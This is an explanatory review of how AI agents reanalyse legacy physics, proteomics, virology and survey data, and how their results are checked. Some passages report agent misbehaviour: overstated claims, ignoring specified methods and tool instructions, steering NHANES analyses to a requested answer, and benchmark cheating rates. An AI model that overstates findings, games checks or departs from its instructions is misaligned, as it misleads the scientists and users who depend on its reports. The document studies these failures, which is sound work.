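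In the Higgs analysis, the agents did make the repair. Their first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. It assumed an arbitrary 35% uncertainty on the top-quark background, although the agents had already measured that background in a separate sample and found it about 35% lower than in the simulation. When they used this measurement in the fit, the signal strength rose to 1.20.

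Using the measurement was clearly the better choice, but the first result's pull was only −0.5, too small to reveal the mistake. The agents also made the change after seeing an answer lower than theory predicts, and might not have looked for a problem if that answer had been 1.0.

The same analysis contained a faulty goodness-of-fit test. This kind of test measures how well a model describes the data. It gives a *p*-value, the chance of seeing a fit at least this poor if the model is right. The agents' first version gave about 0.99 for every fit. After they replaced it with a standard test, the main fit had a *p*-value of 0.065, narrowly passing the usual limit of 0.05.

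The repeated *p*-values of 0.99 were a warning sign. When a model is right, *p*-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a series near 1 is as suspicious as a series near 0. A simple test of such a check is to give it an obviously wrong model and see whether the *p*-value drops.

Moreno and colleagues also rebuilt the Higgs model in a second program, from the CMS collaboration, and the two programs gave almost identical results. This is strong evidence that the fitting software did what the agents intended. But both programs used the same selected events and assumptions, so a mistake in those would appear in both results. A preliminary run of the same prompt with two other AI models gave compatible but noticeably different signal strengths.

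### A measurement with nothing to compare

The Lund jet plane analysis is different because nobody had published this measurement for electron-positron collisions. A quark from a Z decay radiates gluons, which radiate more gluons, producing a jet. The Lund jet plane maps these emissions, with the angle of each one on one axis and its sideways momentum on the other.

The agents split each of about 1.29 million events from 1994 into two halves. In each half they combined the charged particles into a tree, then worked back through it and recorded each branch off the main line. After unfolding, they found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 emissions per half. The statistical uncertainty is only 0.0014, so more data of the same kind would barely reduce the total uncertainty.

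Here the agents could not have been steering towards a known answer, but there is also no published value that could expose an error. The agents repeated the unfolding with other starting guesses, which changed the average by less than 0.02%, and with a different mathematical method, which changed it by 0.19%. Data from three other years agreed to within 0.11%. These checks are useful, but they all depend on the one surviving simulation of the ALEPH detector. If that simulation records too few particles, for example, the correction would be too large in every check.

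Most surprisingly, the density of emissions is 9–18% higher than modern simulation programs predict. In an early draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded those programs "at high significance". The agents withdrew the claim after a reviewer agent found that they had handled the correlations between uncertainties too simply. The final version treats the gap mainly as a difference in the overall number of emissions, which physicists might remove by adjusting the programs.

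A mismatch in definitions could also cause such a gap. The agents counted a particle as stable if it typically travels more than 10 millimetres before decaying. Two common neutral particles, the short-lived kaon and the lambda, are stable by that rule, so they do not appear in a map of charged particles. In the real detector, many of them decay into pairs of charged particles. If the old simulation counted those pairs and the modern programs did not, the corrected data would be too high. The average from the data was only 1.3% below the old simulation's value, which is a reason to check that both simulations used the same definition.

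Moreno and colleagues examined this analysis more closely than most of the others, and they present it as a candidate for other physicists to test. No independent repeat seems to have appeared. DELPHI recorded the same kind of collisions with a different detector, and its public release includes simulation code, which ALEPH's does not. A measurement of DELPHI data would not share the faults of ALEPH's simulation, and physicists could generate new simulated events to test the correction.

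## Re-analysing deposited biological data

Unlike the LEP data, most deposits in public biological archives come from one laboratory and accompany one paper. Anyone who reuses a deposit may have only its files and that paper to work from.

### What a deposit contains

A proteomics experiment measures the amounts of thousands of proteins in a set of samples. The laboratory usually uploads the raw files from its mass spectrometer to a public repository such as PRIDE. Researchers analyse these files with a program that matches the signals to known proteins and estimates the amount of each. They then adjust for differences between samples, deal with missing values and test which proteins changed. The main result is often a list of differentially expressed proteins, whose amounts differ between two groups of samples by more than chance would explain.

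Recomputing that list requires the settings for every step. These may be scattered across the text, the supplementary files and a code repository, and the researchers may never have written some down. In *Omics Data Discovery Agents*, Hutton and Meyer (2026) used a language model to search 2,442 full-text papers, mostly on proteomics. It found references to raw data in 52% of them and to a processed table of amounts in 29%, but to both in only 19%.

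An invented example shows how much one unreported choice can matter. On a logarithmic scale where each unit is a doubling, a protein measures 20.0, 20.2 and 19.8 in three untreated samples. It measures 19.0 and 19.2 in two treated samples, and the instrument did not detect it in a third.

| Treatment of the missing value | Apparent fall | *p*-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out | 1.9-fold | 0.01 |
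| Replaced with a low value, 16 | 3.8-fold | 0.14 |

Researchers often replace a missing reading with a low value, because there may have been too little protein to detect. Here that makes the fall in the protein look bigger but much less certain, so the protein misses the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 and drops off the list. Both choices are defensible, and a reader who doesn't know which one the laboratory made can't be sure of reproducing its list.

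### Re-quantifying proteins from published papers

Hutton and Meyer built a group of agents to re-analyse deposited data. The agents fetch papers from PubMed Central, a free archive, and a separate language model records where each paper's data and code are. The agents then download the raw files, choose one of two standard programs for estimating protein amounts, and take the settings from the paper. If the paper doesn't give a setting, they use a default and flag it. They run packaged copies of the programs instead of writing new code for this step, which removes one source of silent errors.

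On 39 papers that Hutton and Meyer had checked by hand, the system correctly located 91 datasets, missed 11 and got 8 wrong. It also listed 73 files, mostly supplementary ones, that might or might not count as processed data. Just over 90% of its finds were correct if the ambiguous files are excluded, or 53% if they all count as errors. Some errors were identifiers for datasets that don't exist, which are easy to catch by looking them up in the repository.

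Hutton and Meyer then tried re-quantification on two papers. In a study of liver fibrosis (scarring), the agents found fewer proteins than the original researchers, but their amounts for the proteins found by both had a correlation above 0.95 with the original amounts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some proteins are thousands of times more common than others. If amounts typically vary from protein to protein by a factor of about six, two tables could have a correlation of 0.95 and still typically differ by a factor of 1.8, which is at least as large as many of the changes biologists look for.

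The other paper, by Taneera and colleagues, describes how reducing the activity of one gene affected a line of insulin-producing cells. They quantified 9,006 proteins with version 1.8.1 of the program DIA-NN. The agent at first had only version 2.3.1, with which it found 7,729 proteins. With version 1.8.1, it found 9,530. It flagged the version mismatch, but even when it had both versions, it chose the newer one until explicitly told to match the paper.

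The agent's first list of differentially expressed proteins overlapped with the published list by 37%. After Hutton and Meyer told it to reproduce the paper's preprocessing, the overlap rose to 63%. This figure measures agreement with one published list, not accuracy, and Hutton and Meyer don't say what it is a percentage of. If each list had 100 proteins and they shared 63, the shared proteins would be 63% of the published list but 46% of all the proteins on either list.

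Gene lists like these are often unstable. *REDE* (2026) compared gene activity in independent groups of patients with the same cancer and found that the groups' top 25 genes overlapped by 0–28%. The agent, however, started from the same raw files as Taneera and colleagues, so differences between samples can't explain why their lists disagree.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

The disagreement could come from a mistake by the agent, an error or omission in the paper, or a legitimate difference in method. Taneera and colleagues used existing R packages to fill in missing values and test for changes, while the agent wrote Python code to imitate those packages. This could explain much of the disagreement, but Hutton and Meyer did not test whether it does.

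One way to find out is to swap the steps one at a time, which requires the original researchers' protein table and code as well as the raw files:

| Protein table | Statistical code | Likely cause of a poor match with the published list |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' | Researchers' | The published list does not follow from the deposited table and code |
| Researchers' | Agent's | The statistics differ |
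| Agent's | Researchers' | The protein amounts differ |

This locates the disagreement, but finding out which analysis is right requires looking at the disputed proteins. If most of them have *p*-values just above the cutoff in one analysis and just below it in the other, a small difference in method is the likely cause. A protein that falls tenfold in one analysis but doesn't change in the other is probably the result of a mistake. An experienced analyst could also help by following the published methods. If that person also reached only 63%, the published description would probably be incomplete.

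Checking only the overlap between lists of proteins can miss a very serious error. The agent worked out from the file names which samples were the untreated controls. If it had swapped the two groups, every increase would have become a decrease, but the same proteins would still have been on the list. A comparison should therefore include the direction of each change. Hutton and Meyer's agents compared directions across three studies of liver fibrosis, and 11 of 18 proteins from a human study also increased in mice, although the size of the change differed considerably for most proteins.

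Hutton and Meyer worked from raw files, but they set out to use papers whose processed data were also public. An older deposit with only raw files would be harder to reanalyse, and nobody could do the swap test on it.

### Retrieving viral sequences

An agent can also spoil an analysis by downloading the wrong records. NCBI Virus, a US government website, brings together virus sequences from several databases. Virologists select sequences by setting filters such as host, place and date. Programs can't use many of these filters directly, so an agent has to reproduce the selection by combining information from several sources.

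In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 120 such requests. People had found the correct number of sequences for each request by applying the filters by hand on the website. The group also built gget virus, a program that turns a set of filters into a fixed series of database queries. The table gives the share of runs in which each system returned exactly the right number.

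| System | On its own | Told to use gget virus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Without gget virus, some agents stopped partway through long downloads, which arrive in batches of up to 1,000 records. Others applied filters wrongly. Old records could be difficult even for a careful agent. For example, three influenza sequences from Korea had an empty location field and listed only "Asia" as the region. The country appeared in the virus name, such as "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". The website also searches the name, and gget virus does the same.

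Laura Luebbert, one of the study's senior researchers, describes the consequences of a bad retrieval in a June 2026 post for Anthropic. The task was to retrieve nearly complete Ebola sequences from people in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, and the correct number was 266. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the six systems, returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences in three runs of the same prompt.

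Luebbert and colleagues used the sequences to estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor, which helps show when an outbreak began. Viruses gain mutations at a fairly steady rate. Suppose each line of descent gains 20 a year. If two samples taken on the same day have each gained 5 since they split, their common ancestor existed three months earlier. The hand-picked sequences gave January 2014, the run with 106 sequences gave April 2014, and one of the smaller sets gave 1922.

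The agent's April date for the common ancestor looks believable but cannot be right for the whole outbreak, because health officials had already confirmed Ebola in Guinea in March. The agent had missed the sequences from Guinea. The method may still have worked correctly on the sequences it received, since a smaller group of viruses can have a more recent common ancestor.

Missing sequences alone can't explain 1922 in the same way, since an ancestor of the whole set is also an ancestor of every subset. Either the set included viruses that didn't belong, or the program's estimate of the mutation rate was wrong, perhaps because it had so few sequences or some had wrong dates.

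Using gget virus did not remove every error. Some agents filtered its correct output again and lost records, and in 25 runs GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool despite being instructed to. Repeating a request is not a reliable check. Without the tool, GPT-5.5 gave almost perfectly consistent counts across three runs, but nearly 9% of its answers were wrong, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes.

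Nasri and colleagues scored only the number of sequences, so an agent that returned 22 wrong records instead of the right 22 would have passed. They designed the test and the tool, and took the reference answers from the website that the tool imitates. The large improvement is still convincing for this task, because the tool applies the filters the same way each time. The records were real and uncleaned, though the group chose the requests, including some deliberately difficult ones. Neither the website nor the tool can correct a wrong collection date in the original record.

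### Questions with objective answers

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which experts wrote questions about real datasets. The answers are facts that do not depend on anyone's analysis, rather than published conclusions. One question asks which virus had infected a patient, based on RNA sequences from that patient, and the answer comes from a separate laboratory test. Another asks which gene the experimenters had disabled. Agents can use any method and are graded only on their final answer.

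Agents can use biological databases but are not allowed to look up the original datasets online (*Scientific Agents*, 2026). Most of the data are raw or minimally processed sequences. However, the experts chose questions that the data could answer, and each expert had to submit a notebook showing that the relevant signal was there. A real legacy file may not contain the answer.

Up to five other experts tried each question. Of the questions, 76 were solved by at least one of them and the remaining 23 by none. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the 76 and 29.6% on the 23, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.8% and 5.2%, respectively.

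Each model attempted every question five times. Of the easier questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% four or five times and 9% once or twice. Of the harder ones, 44% fell into each group. These percentages and the model's overall score imply that it solved nine of the harder questions at least once, four of them reliably and four only once or twice. A scientist who ran the model once on a question it solved only once or twice in five attempts would probably get a wrong answer.

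The newest scores are higher. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on 5 November with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.3%. Combining Mythos Preview's two April scores gives about 70%, but the comparison is rough because Vals AI ran the models in different software and, judging by the leaderboard's error counts, apparently used 90 questions instead of 99. Each score is the average of three runs, or 270 answers, so the gap between first and second place is only four answers. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.37 per question, compared with $2.95 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

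Even the best model gets almost one answer in five wrong. Vals AI found that when models failed, they overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty. Some failures are refusals by filters meant to prevent the misuse of biology, and these can't mislead anyone.

### OpenScientist and curated clinical data

OpenScientist, the open-source system that built the survival model from blood proteins, had easier data to start from, mostly curated tables. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) ran it on four main case studies, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, it had to find which blood measurement best predicted brain-scan results for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Like Kosmos in its test on unpublished metabolic data, OpenScientist reached the same main result as human analysts.

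Roberts and colleagues ran OpenScientist ten times and present the result of the final run. The system initially read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no scan result as having no significant amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as different people and used a cut-off from the literature instead of the study's own. The researchers found these errors, rewrote the instructions and uploaded a file without the duplicates. Their result therefore shows what the system can do with cleaned data and guidance from experts who know what to look for.

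Roberts and colleagues report that every script in their study matched the numbers in the report, but that check would not catch a script that counts missing scans as negative results. Suppose a study had scans for 100 people with amyloid and 100 without, and no scans for another 50 people, half of whom had amyloid. If the script treated all 50 as amyloid-free, a perfect blood test would appear to give 25 false alarms among 150 people. The false-alarm rate in the report would be wrong but would still match the script.

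In the survival study, the model correctly predicted which of two people would die first in 79.6% of comparable pairs, against 61.5% for a model using only age and sex. That baseline seems low for people aged 18 to 99, since age is usually a strong predictor of death, so the size of the improvement should be checked. In a study of brain cells, OpenScientist analysed many cells from only eight donors without properly accounting for the similarity between cells from the same donor. It also based part of its explanation on a gene whose activity differed by about 1%.

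The most revealing test used 162 samples from different stages of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Roberts and colleagues also gave OpenScientist a copy of the data with the stage labels shuffled, which should remove any real link between genes and stages. OpenScientist found 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data. It flagged the shuffled data as poor but suggested processing them differently "to recover biological signal", although they contained none. The 582 differences are also suspicious, because correcting for tests on thousands of genes should normally leave few or none. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some hypotheses still had statistical support after the shuffle.

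The analysis found the most differences between healthy samples and the earliest precancerous stage, whether the labels were real or shuffled. Shuffled labels carry no information about the disease, so this repetition is a reason to doubt that the finding is biological, though Roberts and colleagues treat it as support. Those two groups may have had more samples, which makes differences easier to detect.

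### Longer tasks on real files

*OmicsBench* tests agents on datasets of 365 kilobytes to 8.4 gigabytes from published studies. Agents receive each of its 97 tasks as a series of requests that build on one another. The 12 models tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 out of 1, or between 0.54 and 0.67 when they could retry after learning that an answer was wrong. Scores fell after the first request in a session and were lower for requests that depended on earlier answers.

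Many of the errors occurred because agents ignored the stated method. Some agents returned far more genes than requested, while others replaced the specified filter with their own. An agent could also fail by testing only genes it had chosen itself instead of the whole dataset. One agent's preference for the newest version of DIA-NN was a milder problem because it was visible in the output. The tests leave out deposits whose published results make no sense, because human experts and a reviewer agent selected tasks that the papers could support.

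*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues) gives agents less guidance. Each of its 100 tests provides raw sequencing data and a description of the situation, and the agent has to work out the right analysis for tracking pathogens. The best agent passed about half. Even agents that chose the right workflow made mistakes in details such as the choice of reference sequence or threshold.

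## False, overstated and already known findings

An agent can read every value correctly, run code without bugs and still report something false. This often happens because it tried many ideas and reported the one that looked best, or because it drew a stronger conclusion than the data support. A finding can also be true but already known.

### Testing many ideas on one dataset

A scientist testing whether zinc in a river depends on rainfall starts by assuming that there is no link, which is called the null hypothesis. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. When there is no link, about one test in 20 will still give a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance.

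Suppose an agent runs 200 independent tests on an old dataset, and none of the effects it tests for is real. At a significance threshold of 0.05, an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 tests will be significant, all of them false positives. The number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 30,000. Checking the calculations would not help, because the code and each *p*-value are correct.

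AI scientist systems can easily run enough tests to produce false positives by chance. If each of the 166 data-analysis tasks in an average Kosmos run tested one idea and all the ideas were wrong, about eight would still look significant at the 5% level.

The standard remedy is a stricter cutoff. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 200 tests a *p*-value has to be below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5% at most. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It ranks the *p*-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest, looks for the highest rank *k* at which

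*p*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

and accepts the *k* smallest. In an invented example, 20 of the 200 ideas are true, and each true idea has an 80% chance of passing the ordinary cutoff of 0.05. The table gives the average results.

| Method | Cutoff | True ideas found (of 20) | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 0.05 | 16 | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 0.002 | 8 | 0.4 |
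| Bonferroni | 0.00025 | 4 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, 9 of the 25 findings are false. The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false positives but misses 16 of the 20 true ideas. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for an exploratory search, as long as someone will test the leads on other data.

Both methods require the total number of tests. Suppose an agent reports a single test with a *p*-value of 0.003, which looks convincing. If it had tried 200 ideas and reported only this one, there would be a 45% chance of getting a *p*-value that low even if none of the effects were real. A reader could not tell from the reported test that the others had been run.

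Attempts can go unreported without anyone hiding them. An agent's software may condense the early part of a long session, or the agent may leave failed ideas out of its summary. A user may restart a run that produced nothing interesting. Variations on one idea, such as the same test with different cutoffs or with outliers removed, are also hard to count. At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive among 20 versions is 5% if they always agree and 64% if they are independent. Real variations fall somewhere in between, so even a complete log isn't always enough to calculate an exact correction.

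### Public datasets with many users

Multiple testing is a worse problem in old public datasets, because nobody counts all the tests that researchers have run on them. NHANES, for example, is a large American survey that combines interviews with medical examinations and blood tests. If a survey like this covered 100 possible causes and 100 health conditions, there would be 10,000 pairs to test. If none of the links were real, about 500 would still be significant at the 5% level. Each could become a separate paper that reports one test, so no single paper would seem to need a correction for multiple testing.

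In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues found 341 papers that each linked one factor in NHANES to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October. They suspect the increase comes from paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) using AI. The timing is consistent with this, but the counts don't show which papers AI helped to write.

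Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, used NHANES to show how easily an agent can reach the answer its user wants. They gave two agents the same data from 2017–2018. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose which people to include, how to weight them, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression score. Both agents succeeded. This table puts their results in the same units:

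| Agent's instructions | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two agents' numbers conflict much less than their conclusions, which Fa and Culjak call conflicting. The interval from the agent told to find no link includes −0.045, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the other agent's result. That agent could fairly report that it found no evidence of a link, but a claim that vitamin D has no link with depression would be overstated.

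The effect is also tiny. Even a difference of 50 nmol/L in vitamin D would go with a difference of only about 0.2 points on the depression questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 27. A link would not show that vitamin D protects against depression, because depressed people may spend less time outdoors and so get less of the sunlight their skin needs to make vitamin D. Correcting for the number of tests would not prevent this misinterpretation, because the link itself would be real.

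The experiment used only one pair of agents, and each was asked to find a particular result. It is good evidence that users can get the answer they prefer, but it doesn't show much about how often agents disagree without such a request.

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's data analysis should come with the agent's best attempts to refute it. Human researchers often skip such attempts because they take time, but an agent can run them with little effort. They should be good at exposing findings that depend on one arbitrary choice. They can't rule out an unmeasured cause, so Fa and Culjak want agents' findings treated as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. For many legacy data sets an experiment is impossible, and the closest substitute is usually an independent set of measurements, such as those from another station on the same river.

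In POPPER, agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis. The system converts each *p*-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In a properly designed series, an agent can multiply the e-values together and stop when the product reaches 20. E-values of 4 and 6 would be enough, since their product is 24. This rule keeps the chance of a false positive at or below 5%, however many tests the agent runs. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent leaves out unfavourable tests, whose e-values are below 1 and would have lowered the product.

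### Three models and one Higgs measurement

Agents can also disagree when given the same neutral instructions. Moreno and colleagues gave their CMS Higgs prompt to three AI models, each running in the same framework on the same public data. Theory predicts a signal strength of 1. Claude Opus 4.8 found 1.20 ± 1.13. The result from GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, was also near or somewhat above 1. Claude Fable 5 got a slightly negative value, which means there were fewer events than the background alone should have produced.

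Moreno and colleagues describe the three results as compatible because all the uncertainties are large. This is a lenient test, since the agents analysed the same data. Part of each uncertainty allows for chance fluctuations in the collisions, and the agents shared those fluctuations wherever they selected the same events. The two Claude results differ by more than 1.2, which is larger than the signal that theory predicts. Most of that difference probably comes from the agents' choices, including which events they selected.

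Each model ran only once, so we can't conclude that one is better at this than another. A second run of the same model might have differed from the first as much as the models differed from each other. In the Claude Opus 4.8 run, replacing one assumption about the background changed the result from 0.34 to 1.20, so another run that kept the old assumption could have reported 0.34. Moreno and colleagues say they did not have the token budget for repeat runs.

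Physicists normally include the effects of their own choices in the systematic uncertainty, but an agent can include only the alternatives it identifies. Someone who ran a single model would see one number and its uncertainty, and wouldn't know that another model would have found no signal. If someone ran all three models and published only the result closest to 1, it would look like a successful reproduction. This is the same problem as unrecorded attempts, but with whole analyses instead of single tests.

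### How many of Kosmos's statements were right

The Kosmos paper contains one of the few measurements of how often the statements in an AI scientist system's reports are accurate. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge each one as supported or refuted. They published only percentages for the separate types of statement, but just one set of whole numbers fits them:

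| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Implied count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Scientific literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The experts could read the report for context, but not the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. For a statement based on data, they wrote their own analysis in Python and checked whether the results supported its central idea, even if the numbers differed slightly. For a statement about the literature, they searched for papers themselves. They could answer "unsure" at first, but if that was because the statement was unclear, the organisers clarified it and asked for a definite answer.

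Withholding the code was a good decision, because an expert who reran Kosmos's own script would have reproduced any mistake in it. In one refuted statement, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. The expert found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice.

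To judge interpretations, the experts read a summary of the relevant results, assumed it was correct without doing any analysis themselves, and decided whether Kosmos had drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. So an interpretation could pass even if the result behind it was wrong. If errors in interpretation and data analysis are unrelated, the chance that an interpretation is reasonable and rests on one correct data analysis is about 0.579 × 0.855, or 50%.

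One refuted interpretation from the same mouse study relied on a small difference in membrane fats. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of these fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that the experimenters kept warm. Kosmos took this as evidence of a mechanism that could help preserve membranes in the cold. The expert doubted that such a small change meant anything, especially since the untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value, and their evaluators noticed that it often overstated its claims.

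Even a supported statement can be weak evidence. Kosmos reported that the correlation between two other substances fell from 0.910 to 0.744 and was no longer significant after Kosmos accounted for a third substance. The expert got the same numbers. But the group had only six mice, and in a group that small a correlation as strong as 0.744 would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the loss of significance doesn't show that the third substance explains the link.

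The percentages are rough, particularly for interpretations. With 11 correct out of 19, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 77%. That range treats the statements as independent, although one early mistake can spoil several in the same report. Three reports are also too few to show how accuracy varies between fields or between tidy and messy data. Mitchener and colleagues chose them as representative, but the runs in their paper used well-prepared data and sometimes had help based on earlier failures. The instructions for a study of solar cells, for example, included a warning about a quantity that Kosmos had previously miscalculated.

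The evaluation also covered only what Kosmos wrote, so it could not reveal important results that Kosmos had missed. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't test whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at an accuracy of 79.4% about five of them would be wrong. The errors will sometimes be in minor details and sometimes in the main conclusion.

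Trehan and Chopra found cruder overstatement in their machine-learning projects with 2025 models. One agent declared its hypothesis validated when its prediction error was exactly zero, but this was because the program had been predicting a dummy signal. In tests for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These tests are not specific to science.

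### True findings that are not new

One of the paper drafts in Trehan and Chopra's study contained the claim that it was the "first ever" comprehensive assessment of its subject. An agent can't establish this from the data it has analysed, because novelty depends on what everyone else has done. The usual evidence for novelty is a search that found no earlier work of the same kind.

Even after a good literature search, a pattern that looks new is more likely to be already known if it comes from a heavily studied archive. Suppose an agent finds 100 real patterns in an archive, and its search catches 90% of those already published. If 50 of the patterns are known, the search will miss 5, so 5 of the 55 that look new (9%) will be old. If 90 are known, it will miss 9, so 9 of the 19 that look new (47%) will be old.

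*AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, had agents search archived NASA lidar data from Mexico. Lidar measures the shape of the ground with laser pulses, some of which pass through gaps in the forest canopy. The agents found a Maya site that, as far as Miotti could tell, nobody had reported. Miotti, who is not an archaeologist, received an official reply from the Mexican government within 72 hours of having the idea.

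The archaeologist Sarah Parcak objected that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had published the site long before. A team directed by Estrada-Belli had used NASA lidar data covering 95,000 square kilometres for a 2025 paper on the size of the ancient Maya population. Estrada-Belli sent Parcak images of the site. Miotti then corrected the announcement, explaining that the agents had missed the site in their literature review and had rediscovered it.

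The site is real, so the agents interpreted the lidar data correctly here. Experts had found it independently, which makes it a useful accidental test. But one success doesn't show how many other sites the agents missed or how many natural hills they mistook for ruins.

Parcak pointed out that the site was missing from the Mexican government's database, which doesn't mean that nobody knew about it. A survey of 95,000 square kilometres may also show an individual site only as a dot on a map or a row in a supplementary table, where a word search would not find it. A better check would have been for the agent to list the papers that used the same NASA files and compare the coordinates of their sites with its own. Another would have been to ask an archaeologist who works with lidar in the region, and Parcak's response suggests that the answer would have come at once.

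The same caution applies to Moreno and colleagues' claim to have made the first Lund plane measurement on electron–positron collisions. Their library lacked more than half of the catalogued ALEPH literature, so finding no earlier measurement in it would be weak evidence by itself. They do say that the measurement is the first only to their knowledge, and the physicists who worked on LEP could still correct the claim.

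### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A literature search cannot find unpublished work. This limit is central to a dispute over the enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026.

The system occurs in phages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

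One of the 20 was a system that Anthropic named ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats of about 200 letters each. An agent noticed the repeats while looking directly at the DNA sequence. A conventional program could easily have missed them because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance.

With 200,000 enzymes to choose from, some will have odd neighbours by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the repeats themselves, because random DNA would practically never contain a long row of matching 200-letter units. It is harder to tell whether the repeats and the enzyme work together or just lie side by side. Anthropic's scientists found that the row is copied into separate short RNA molecules during an infection, which suggests that the repeats have some use. But as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes,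 the scientists acknowledge in their technical report that they have not shown the enzyme to be active. Nobody knows what ART does for the virus. The comparison with CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing, is based on the layout of the repeats, and there is no evidence that ART edits anything.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was new. He told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years, had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published any of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems".

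Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it unpublished information. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Its announcement had already acknowledged that previous studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself, so Anthropic claims novelty for the repeats and the partner gene.

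Mestre later told CNN, according to Recul's summary, that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking it, and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic's own accounts of the human role differ somewhat. According to its announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Bot Mutiny reports that the technical paper divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are consistent if the announcement refers only to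 the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their choice of what to search for could alone have brought considerable expert knowledge into the prompt.

The available evidence is consistent with both Anthropic's claim that nobody had published a description of ART and Mestre's claim that his team had already found it. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could settle who noticed the repeats first, but establishing how Claude noticed them would take Anthropic's training records and the full logs of the search, including the prompt. If the logs record an agent reading the sequence and remarking on the repeats, as the technical paper describes, that would support an independent rediscovery, though a model can also recognise a pattern because something in its training made it look familiar.

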